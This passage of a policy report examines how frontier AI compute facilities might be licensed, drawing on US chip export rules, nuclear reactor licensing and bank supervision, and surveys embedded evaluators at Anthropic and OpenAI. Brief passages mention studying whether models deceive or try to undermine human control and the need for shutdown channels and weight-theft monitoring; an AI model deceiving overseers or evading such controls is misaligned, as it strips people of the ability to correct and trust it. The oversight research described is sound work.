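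These limits had a geopolitical aim and would be of little use in a domestic license. The security and accounting rules are more relevant. They were close to the fixed rules Mowshowitz wanted, although BIS kept some discretion over matters such as foreign influence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the rule imposed licensing and quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products," regardless of their use or the size of the cluster (SIA (2025)). This objection is strong against a worldwide system covering individual chips, but it would be weaker against a license that applied only to very large facilities.

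### The end of the AI Diffusion rule

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, and with some of its main security conditions in January 2026 (BIS, 2025). On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations for another 18 months. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that companies ignoring it were taking a risk. BIS rescinded it on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the bureau never enforced the rule, so the cost and effectiveness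 of its facility conditions are unknown.

The episode also shows how easily the government can abandon conditions set by an agency's rules. Export law let BIS create the data center program without a public comment period and put it into effect the day it was published. The next administration disabled the stricter version with a press release. A license written into a statute would be harder to abandon, though an agency could still neglect to enforce it.

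### Chips for the Gulf states and China

The administration continued to attach conditions to large chip exports, but it negotiated them separately with each buyer. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the export of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on the condition that both companies meet security and reporting requirements. Its announcement described these requirements only in general terms, so outsiders could not easily judge whether they were as strict as those in the AI Diffusion rule or whether the companies were meeting them.

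In January 2026, BIS published more detailed terms for chips bound for China (Federal Register, 2026). The terms required independent testing of the chips, and buyers had to check their customers and block unauthorized remote users. Exports of a given chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. An ordinary export license can thus carry some of the same duties as the validated end user program, and publishing those duties lets other companies see what the government expects.

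### What is in force in December 2026

The worldwide license requirement is gone, but exporters still need a license to send chips to many countries, including the Gulf states and countries under arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November rule extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts buyers whose parent company is American if the exporter files reports. The rule also requires licenses for some chips in data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

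It is less clear whether the Data Center Validated End User program survives. Gayed (2026) reports in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the November rule removed it. But BIS's summary mentions only rescinding changes made by the AI Diffusion rule, and the program predates that rule, so by that description the original October 2024 version could still be available. The universal and national versions were part of the AI Diffusion rule, so they should have ended with it in either case.

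The program may never have had many members. BIS expected ten applications. When the program began, the public list of approved end users contained no data centers, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), and it is uncertain whether the committee approved any later. The program therefore offers a detailed model of an application and a set of duties, but little evidence of how well either works.

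### Control through the chip supply

The US government's power over a foreign data center comes from the operator's need for more American chips. That need is strong while the technology is advancing quickly. Record computing power is doubling every seven months, so a leading site that received no new chips for 14 months would have about a quarter of the computing power of a rival that kept pace. An operator planning to expand therefore has good reason to file its reports and admit inspectors.

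The threat of removal from the approved list is weaker once a site has its chips, because removal stops new deliveries but does not shut down the machines already installed. An operator that has all the chips it needs, or can buy them elsewhere, might decide that serving a forbidden customer is worth losing its approval. The United States could still impose export penalties, but it would often need the host government's help to inspect or close the site.

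A data center in Texas can receive chips without an export license. The powers BIS used to create its program for foreign data centers cover exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, not domestic sales or the operation of computers in the United States. But American courts and inspectors can reach a domestic site, so if Congress made it illegal to run a large facility without a license, the government could act against the machines already there. Congress could also use access to chips as leverage, as the export program does, by forbidding sellers to supply unlicensed sites, but this would have little effect on an operator that had no plans to expand.

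The half-yearly inventory and most of the application form could carry over to a domestic license with few changes. Chip sellers could report their domestic deliveries for comparison with the inventory. But BIS designed its conditions to keep chips and model weights away from adversaries, and neither the 2024 program nor the stricter 2025 version required an operator to be able to shut down its computers on a government order.

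## Nuclear reactor licensing as a model

A US nuclear reactor's license, unlike the export approvals for data centers, specifies when the operator must shut down. The operator must also test its safety equipment on a schedule, defend against mock attacks and allow government inspectors to work at the site full-time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licenses, oversees 95 reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. An agency that licensed frontier compute facilities would oversee a similar number at most, since Epoch AI tracks only 99 AI data centers worldwide.

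### From application to operation

A company that wants to build a reactor must first calculate whether the plant's safety systems would cope with possible accidents, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and present the results in a safety analysis report. The company also proposes operating limits and gives its reasons for them. NRC engineers check the calculations, and a panel of independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises the commissioners on the hazards.

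The NRC has to hold a hearing on a new reactor even if nobody objects. Opponents can also challenge particular points in an application. If the agency agrees to hear an objection, the two sides argue it before a panel of judges.

The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how long licensing and construction can take. Its operator applied in March 2008 for a combined license, which covers both construction and operation, and received it in February 2012. Building the reactor took another decade. In August 2022 the NRC confirmed that the finished reactor matched its license and let the operator load fuel. Commercial service began in July 2023.

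Restarting an existing plant is quicker. Holtec asked in September 2023 to reopen Palisades, a closed plant in Michigan. The plant regained operational status under its original license in August 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, although Holtec did not expect to run it at full power until 2026.

The check before fuel loading would suit a compute license well. Before the operator trains anything at the site, inspectors could confirm that the locks, logs and shutdown equipment described in the application are in place.

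### Operating limits and repair deadlines

A reactor's operating limits, called technical specifications, form an appendix to its license (Lochbaum 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). Federal rules require these limits to come from the safety analysis (eCFR, *Technical specifications*). For example, if the analysis assumes a maximum cooling system pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that number becomes a limit in the license, according to an NRC training text.

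The strictest specifications are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that contain radioactive material. Automatic systems must act before the reactor exceeds a limit. If it does exceed one, the operator must shut it down and investigate, and cannot restart it without the NRC's permission.

Other specifications deal with equipment that breaks or fails a test. The standard specifications that the NRC publishes for Westinghouse reactors include this example:

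- One pump fails. The operator has seven days to repair it, and the reactor can keep running in the meantime.
- If the seven days run out, the operator has 6 hours to stop the nuclear reaction and 36 hours to bring the reactor to a cold shutdown. Both periods start at the same moment, so the total is 36 hours and not 42.
- If a second pump fails before the operator has repaired the first, a general shutdown rule takes over, because the specification covers the loss of only one pump.

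Operators also have to test equipment regularly. A test due every 12 hours can slip by a quarter, to 15 hours. But if the operator knows that a device is broken, it counts as failing even when no test is due.

The standard specifications also require the operator to have internal rules that cap the total time a reactor can run with either of two systems out of order. Without a cap, an operator whose systems broke down in turn could repair each one just before its deadline and run the reactor indefinitely without ever having both in working order.

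A compute license could use the same structure. The table gives some possible specifications, with illustrative deadlines.

| Failure | Time to restore | Action if the operator misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One of two independent shutdown channels fails a test | 72 hours | Pause all large training runs within 6 hours |
| Both shutdown channels fail | None | Accept no new jobs and begin a manual shutdown |
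| A rack stops sending usage logs | 24 hours | Switch off the rack |
| Monitoring of traffic leaving the model weight store fails | 10 minutes | Disconnect the store from outside networks |

The license could also include an equivalent of a safety limit. If someone moved model weights out of the secure area without authorization, the operator would have to disconnect the affected systems, report the incident and wait for the agency's permission to reconnect them.

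The repair deadlines would have to reflect how quickly harm could occur. A reactor can run for a week with one pump out of service because an accident that requires that pump is unlikely to happen that week. A thief who has already broken into a compute facility could copy one terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, so a seven-day repair period for the traffic monitor would be too long.

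Some reactor operators can extend the seven days to as many as 30 if they calculate the added risk and recalculate it whenever the plant's condition changes. A compute license should probably not offer this option at first, because nobody has decades of failure data for shutdown channels or traffic monitors at AI sites.

### The design basis threat and mock attacks

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but not how often terrorists will attack. The NRC therefore specifies the characteristics, equipment and tactics of a hypothetical attacking force, called the design basis threat, and requires every plant to be able to defeat it.

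Reactors have to guard against sabotage. Two fuel plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle material such as highly enriched uranium and must also guard against theft. That makes them a closer match for a facility that stores valuable model weights. But stolen uranium would be missing from the inventory, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so a compute facility would have to detect the act of copying.

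The attacker that a regulator tells operators to prepare for determines how much they spend on security and which threats they can ignore. According to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), the NRC assumed a larger attacking force after September 11, 2001, but never required plants to defend themselves against jets or drones. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. NRC rules have also long excused operators from defending against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. A compute license could likewise leave missiles and drones to the military. But it could not exclude foreign governments altogether, because their intelligence agencies are among those most capable of stealing model weights.

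Every three years, the NRC tests each plant's guards. Its inspectors study the site, run tabletop drills on a mock-up, and plan attacks on possible weak points with advice from military special operations personnel. A mock attack force with simulated weapons and explosives then tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. One group of guards takes part in the exercise while the normal shift protects the plant.

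In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises, including some at a fuel plant. The guards' defense was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. According to Lyman, mock attackers achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. The program worked differently then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a plant with an approved security plan can still fail to stop a small team of attackers.

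A compute facility would need separate exercises to test its guards and its networks. In the network exercise, hired hackers could try to copy a dummy file from where the model weights are stored while the agency's staff watched how soon the operator noticed. This exercise would probably find more problems than the one for guards, since even at nuclear plants, cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings in 2025. The NRC expects that number to fall as the plants' programs mature.

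### Resident inspectors

A resident inspector is a government official stationed full-time at a licensed site. The NRC has placed them at reactors since the late 1970s. Its rules have long required operators to give inspectors the same access as regular employees, and forbidden operators' staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The agency rotates inspectors between sites so they don't grow too close to one operator.

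Specialists also visit. Reactors in the top performance category, which included 90 of the 95 in 2025, each receive thousands of hours of inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC also conducted 162 security inspections at reactors and fuel plants in 2025. It grades each finding at a reactor by color, from green for very low significance to red for high significance. More serious findings lead to extra inspections and can result in a shutdown order.

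The NRC discloses when a plant has a serious security finding but keeps the details secret so that attackers cannot use them. A compute licensing agency could do the same. This would avoid the main weakness of Senator Warner's bill, which would put reports on backup power online.

A resident inspector at a compute facility could check doors, count racks and watch shutdown tests, but could not tell what the chips were computing by looking at them. The inspector would also need access to usage records and to the software that assigns jobs to chips, and would have to protect customers' secrets. At a site like Abilene, getting this access would probably mean dealing with Oracle as well as Crusoe.

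Reactor operators and applicants pay for much of the NRC's work through hourly fees, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). The agency's income therefore grows with its workload, but companies have a reason to object to every additional review, even a useful one.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make nuclear licensing faster. President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14300, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. According to POWER Magazine, the order also set licensing deadlines of 18 months for building and operating a new reactor and 12 months for continuing to operate an existing one. By comparison, the licensing review for the new reactors at the Vogtle plant took nearly four years.

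By early December 2026, several of the new rules had taken effect or were about to. Part 53, which the NRC unveiled in March, creates a licensing route for any type of reactor, including those cooled by gas or molten salt, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the procedure for mandatory hearings from May 15. In October the agency finished a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).

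Another October rule changes hearings on objections, which often took years. Hearings will start as soon as the agency accepts an objection, rather than after its technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should finish in about a year. The rule was due to take effect in early December and does not change the safety standards for applicants.

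The largest change is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, described in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). It still appears to be a proposal, although the order's 18-month deadline passed on November 23. A separate rule would narrow the role of the independent expert committee, which would no longer automatically review license renewals. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw it.

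The commission also approved cuts of about 38 percent in safety inspection resources and 50 percent in security inspection resources, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). After the 2026–2028 cycle of mock attacks, operators will run the exercises themselves and the NRC will only observe. The NRC says these changes remove duplication while still covering every important area.

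Lyman argues that it is dangerous to let reactor operators design their own security tests, because they can make the tests easy to pass, and to give some security work to resident inspectors who have no specialized training in it. He also criticizes a proposed security rule that would not count an attack as sabotage if radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits, even if the attack caused a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

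Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to run mock attacks, and Lyman calls their replacement "legally dubious." So a statute may protect a license condition less than it seems to if the agency can reinterpret the wording. A compute licensing law could reduce this risk by specifying who plans each test, who plays the attacker and how often tests take place.

### How well the analogy holds

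Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Those on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear regulators' methods. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

Nuclear reactors and frontier compute facilities are both large, expensive and hard to hide, and a few companies run most of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its case for nuclear-style institutions on the "sheer physicality, scarcity and cost" of training frontier models. Serious harm from either kind of site would be rare but could reach people far away. That justifies checking the site in advance, since fines and lawsuits afterwards could not make up for a disaster.

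*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is a better parallel for AI than nuclear weapons are, because a failure in either civilian nuclear power or AI could cause more damage than the usual compensation systems can cover. Critics of the comparison often have weapons in mind.

AI's hazards, however, are much harder to analyze. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a possible accident into smaller events such as a stuck valve, estimated the probability of each, and combined those probabilities. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), analysts now work at three levels, estimating how often the core would be damaged, how likely radioactive material would be to escape, and what it would do to people and the environment.

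Reactor licensing works because engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that engineers cannot do this for frontier AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments. Nobody can yet derive a safe limit for a model the way an engineer derives a pressure limit for a reactor.

The objection applies more to licenses for models than to licenses for sites. Backup power, door locks and shutdown channels are ordinary engineered systems whose failure rates an analyst can estimate. For theft, the agency can specify the kind of attacker a site must defend against, as the NRC does. The objection still applies at the last of the three levels, where the agency has to decide how much security is enough, because that depends on what a thief could do with the model.

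A more fundamental difference is that model weights can be copied. Most of a reactor's dangerous material stays at the site, and shutting the reactor down makes it safer. Closing a compute facility does nothing about weights that a thief has already copied. Hatz notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A compute license would therefore have to emphasize prevention more than a reactor license does. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that someone could steal or leak a model before its developer releases it, so the weights must be stored securely from the start of training.

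Compute facilities also change much faster than reactors, which can run for 60 years or more on the same basic design. At the current rate, the computing power of the largest AI site grows about sixfold in 18 months, the time the NRC now has to decide on a new reactor. By the time an agency finished reviewing one set of chips, the operator might want to install another.

The NRC partly solves this problem by approving a standard reactor design once and then reviewing only what differs at each site. An agency could likewise approve a standard rack, security layout and shutdown system, and let operators replace chips without a new application if the replacements fit the approved design. That would meet Mowshowitz's condition that routine changes get quick and cheap approval.

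### Whether licensing stalled nuclear power

The usual argument against copying nuclear licensing is that it stopped the United States from building reactors. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* attributes this to an inefficient process under which only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years. That count matches the combined-license process introduced in 1989, under which Vogtle's two new reactors were licensed. It leaves out several reactors with older types of license that started up in the 1990s, and another that started up in 2016.

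Some evidence supports the charge. A four-year review is expensive for a company that has already hired staff and arranged financing, and years of hearings make investors nervous. Gayed argues that the independent committee became a second regulator that rechecked work the NRC's staff had already done.

A faster licensing decision would have solved only part of the problem at Vogtle. Its third reactor took more than 11 years to go from license to commercial service, almost three times as long as the review. Ending automatic committee reviews would also save little. Gayed cites an estimate of 87.5 review hours, or about two weeks of one person's work, and $23,000 in travel for each license renewal. By mid-November 2026, the NRC had received no applications under Part 53, though the rule was only months old.

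Regulation can also slow construction after a builder has its license, because the builder may have to stop and seek approval when it changes an approved design. This makes it hard to separate the cost of licensing from the cost of poor planning or inexperienced contractors. Licensing probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but Vogtle's record does not support treating it as the main cause.

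Delay would hurt a compute facility more than a reactor, since its chips soon become outdated. If a $31 billion site like Abilene lost its value evenly over five years, each month of waiting would waste about $500 million. This is a rough upper estimate, because buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. The agency could avoid most of this cost by reviewing the application during construction and requiring the license only before the chips were switched on. Abilene took 29 months to build, so even an 18-month review that began with land clearing would have finished 11 months before construction did.

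## Bank charters and continuous supervision as a model

Bank regulators have fewer physical limits to enforce than reactor regulators, so they put more weight on judging the people in charge, both before a bank opens and for as long as it operates.

### Getting a national charter

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, charters national banks. A new bank can get a charter from a state instead.

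The founders submit a business plan that explains what the bank will sell, to whom, and how it will control its risks, usually with three years of financial projections. Under its chartering rule, 12 CFR 5.20, the OCC considers whether the managers are competent, whether the bank will have enough capital, and whether it can expect to make a profit and operate safely. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The OCC also checks the backgrounds of the main owners.

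If the plan is good enough, the OCC grants preliminary conditional approval. The founders can then raise the capital, hire staff and build their systems, but they can't yet take deposits. Examiners visit before the bank opens to confirm that everything in the plan exists, and the OCC gives final approval only after that. Preliminary approval can come fairly quickly. Erebor, a bank for technology companies, applied in June 2025 and received it in October.

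For its first few years, a new bank typically needs the OCC's consent before it departs significantly from its business plan. A compute license could likewise require consent before an operator departs significantly from its plan for the facility. When SpaceXAI rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the site went from serving its owner to serving a rival developer. An agency that had approved the site for internal use would want to review customer checks and the protection of model weights before such a switch.

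### Examiners, ratings and findings

The OCC stations examiners full-time at the largest national banks. It gives smaller banks a full examination every 12 or 18 months. By law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They read loan files, board minutes and internal audits, and they test whether the bank's controls catch mistakes.

They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS:

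- **Capital adequacy:** whether the owners' money could absorb likely losses.
- **Asset quality:** whether borrowers will repay their loans and the bank's other investments are sound.
- **Management:** whether the directors and executives understand the bank's risks and control them.
- **Earnings:** whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank.
- **Liquidity:** whether the bank could find cash quickly if depositors wanted their money back.
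- **Sensitivity to market risk:** how badly a change in interest rates or other prices would hurt it.

The bank also gets an overall rating from 1 to 5. Examiners can give some components more weight than others, especially management, so the rating isn't an average. A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can block its expansion plans.

The ratings are confidential, and a bank is not allowed to publish its own. Regulators fear that news of a bad rating would make depositors rush to withdraw their money, which could destroy a bank that might otherwise have recovered.

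When examiners find a serious weakness, they issue a "matter requiring attention." The bank's board must commit to a remedy and a timetable, and examiners later check the result. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many state-chartered banks, also issues a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention." If the bank does not fix the problem, the regulator can impose formal orders and penalties, including limits on growth.

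### Judgment instead of fixed limits

A reactor operator has seven days to repair a broken pump, regardless of who manages the plant. Banks have fixed limits too, such as minimum capital ratios. But even if a bank meets every ratio, examiners can still rate its management a 3 because its executives don't understand what would happen if interest rates rose.

This approach is appealing for AI because models have no equivalent of a reactor's pressure limit. An examiner who knows a company well can notice that the security chief has resigned, or that staff have stopped reporting problems. Regulators could hardly list all such signs in a rulebook.

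It is open to the same abuse that Mowshowitz saw as a weakness of scoring license applicants, and confidential ratings make that abuse harder for outsiders to detect. A compute license should therefore set fixed minimums for things like locks and shutdown tests, and use ratings for the rest.

### A rating for compute operators

A compute operator doesn't need a bank's components, but the same method would work with different ones. The table gives a possible set.

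| Component | What examiners would look at | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Access rights, mock thefts, time taken to notice them | Former employees still have working passwords |
| Customer controls | A sample of customer files compared with actual usage | A small firm suddenly rents 20,000 chips |
| Records | Whether logs match the chip inventory and the power bills | Racks drawing power without reporting any jobs |
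| Shutdown readiness | Unannounced drills, on nights and weekends too | Only one engineer knows the procedure |
| Management | How quickly executives hear of problems and fix them | The same finding comes back year after year |
| Resources | Money and staff for security | Security hiring lags far behind new racks |

Shutdown readiness and the management rating have close counterparts in banking. Shutdown readiness resembles liquidity, since both concern whether a company can quickly do something it rarely has to do. The management rating would matter most during expansion, when an operator adds machines faster than it trains people.

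A rating could also determine how closely an operator is inspected. Operators rated 1 might get routine approval to replace chips, while those rated 3 would have to ask each time. The agency would need to rate each company at a shared site such as Abilene separately, because Crusoe's guards could be excellent while Oracle's customer files are poor.

Unlike a bank, a compute facility has no depositors who might start a run, so the agency could publish an overall rating once the operator had fixed the worst problems and keep only the details secret, as the NRC does.

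### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served startups and their investors, failed on March 10, 2023. It had a California charter, so its federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve rather than the OCC. Its parent company's assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $211 billion. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day.

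Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led an inquiry into what had gone wrong. His *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published in April 2023, put much of the blame on the bank's directors and executives, but it also showed that examiners had seen many of the problems:

- In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's planning for a cash shortage. They still rated its liquidity satisfactory.
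- In May 2022 they issued three urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022 they downgraded the bank's management and began work on an informal agreement that would commit the bank to improvements. They had not finished it when the bank failed.
- In November 2022 they issued a finding on interest rate risk. They had noticed weaknesses in this area in three successive annual examinations. They also planned a downgrade, but the bank failed first.

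The bank had 31 open findings when it collapsed, about three times the average for similar banks.

Barr gave several reasons for the delay. In February 2021, the Fed moved the growing bank from a team that supervised midsized banks to one for large banks, which didn't issue its first ratings of the bank until August 2022. A 2018 law and the Fed's own rule changes had postponed or weakened some requirements for banks of this size. Staff told reviewers that senior officials had wanted less burden on banks and more evidence behind each criticism, so examiners kept gathering evidence when they should have acted.

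Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the review was done by a single board member and relied on a limited number of unnamed interviewees. That is a fair criticism of the claims about the Fed's culture, but it applies much less to the timeline, which is based on letters and ratings the Fed released with the review.

When the bank's model showed too much exposure to interest rates, the bank also changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk. A compute operator could do something similar by reclassifying a failed shutdown test as a practice run, so examiners would need the raw results as well as the operator's summary.

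Rapid growth would be even harder to supervise at compute facilities than at banks. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in roughly two years, and its supervisors couldn't keep up. An operator whose computing capacity doubled every seven months, the rate at which the record for the largest site has grown, would triple in about 11 months. A licensing law could require the agency to reassess an operator whenever its capacity doubled, even if no examination was due.

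The law could also set deadlines, as reactor licensing does. If an operator missed the deadline for fixing a serious problem that examiners had found, a restriction such as a ban on new customers would take effect automatically unless a senior official gave written reasons for waiting. Examiners would then need their colleagues' agreement to delay action rather than to take it.

### Changes to bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

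American regulators have since moved toward fewer criticisms and lighter examinations. Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025, thinks supervisors had spent too much time on paperwork and procedures and too little on the dangers that cause banks to fail. The Silicon Valley Bank record partly supports her view, since examiners issued several findings about governance before they issued one about the bank's bonds.

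In 2025 the OCC, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) stopped using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticizing banks. Banks had complained that examiners used this vague category to pressure them to drop lawful but unpopular customers. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed limiting findings mostly to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The Fed gave its examiners similar instructions that autumn. It also planned to cut the supervision and regulation staff at its Washington headquarters by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. From January 2026, the OCC dropped examination procedures for small banks that its policies, but not the law, had required.

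The Fed also loosened its separate rating system for large banking groups, which has three components. A group used to lose its "well managed" status, and with it some freedom to expand, if it was rated "deficient" on any one component. Under the version the Fed adopted in November 2025, a group can keep that status with one such rating, unless it is the most severe kind. Bowman argued for the change on the grounds that about two-thirds of large groups had unsatisfactory ratings in early 2024 even though most met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity.

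But in 2022 the parent of Silicon Valley Bank had just one deficient rating, for governance and controls. Under the new rule, it would apparently have counted as well managed seven months before it collapsed.

A compute agency would find Bowman's approach hard to copy, even if it is right for banks. Bank regulators can focus on material financial risk because they have measures of it, such as capital ratios. No comparable measure exists for the danger of a stolen or uncontrolled model, and until one does, weak management may be the best early warning.

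### Embedded assessors at AI companies

AI companies have begun to adopt a voluntary version of the resident examiner. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and rejects the comparison.

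On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders with deep access can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The six METR team members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

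For its reports of November 5, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spend eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed staff about fifteen times, reviewed internal data and took no payment. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours of work, while a well-run reactor gets thousands of hours of inspection.

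METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also publicly disagreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A bank examiner with a similar doubt could have demanded a response by a set date.

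OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16 it announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine human control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether they can see more than the agreement covers.

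Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI |
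|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All the bank's affairs, by law | Like an employee's, by the company's choice | Selected models, tests and records |
| Publication | Ratings and findings stay secret; formal orders are usually public | Public reports, with redactions | Public reports, with redactions and further limits |
| Power to require changes | Yes, through the agency | None | None |

The further limits at OpenAI are important. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. But OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and both groups can publicly explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its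 full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on executives but belongs to the organization under review.

Bank examiners publish less than any of these assessors. They can keep their findings confidential because their agency can punish a bank that ignores one. An evaluator without legal power has no leverage except publicity, so each redaction weakens its position.

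There is also a scientific reason to publish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control are unsettled, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to trust opaque judgments. Bank examiners, by contrast, can apply accounting standards that outsiders already understand. A compute agency could publish its test methods and its reasons for each type of rating so that other experts could find mistakes.

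These assessors study AI developers rather than the companies that run their data centers, so they can't replace site inspectors. Still, much of what they examine would interest a licensing agency. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Bank examiners assess similar things under "management."

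Gyges's main objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also considers METR too small for the job and too close to Anthropic, since some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes part of this, warning that the approach may have little effect if companies give evaluators insufficient access or ignore their findings.

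A license could solve the authority problem by making examiners' access a condition of operating. The agency would choose the examiners, charge operators a general fee to cover their costs, and act on what they found. Social ties would be harder to deal with, because most people who understand these systems have worked with AI companies or know people who do. Banking law bars a large bank's lead examiners from taking a job there for a year after they leave the government, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols. A compute agency would probably need such a rule too, along with salaries high enough to retain its examiners.

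## Foreign ownership and fitness tests for license holders

In August 2012, a panel of judges at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that the company planning a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, could not get a license because its sole owner was a French company. A law on compute facilities would have to settle whether foreign-owned companies can hold licenses, since foreign investors already finance many large AI sites. It would also need a way to keep out dishonest or incompetent owners from any country.

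### The Calvert Cliffs refusal

The project began as a nearly equal partnership between the American company Constellation Energy and Électricité de France (EDF), which was mostly owned by the French government. In 2010 Constellation withdrew because of the cost of securing federal loan guarantees, according to World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence*, and EDF bought its share.

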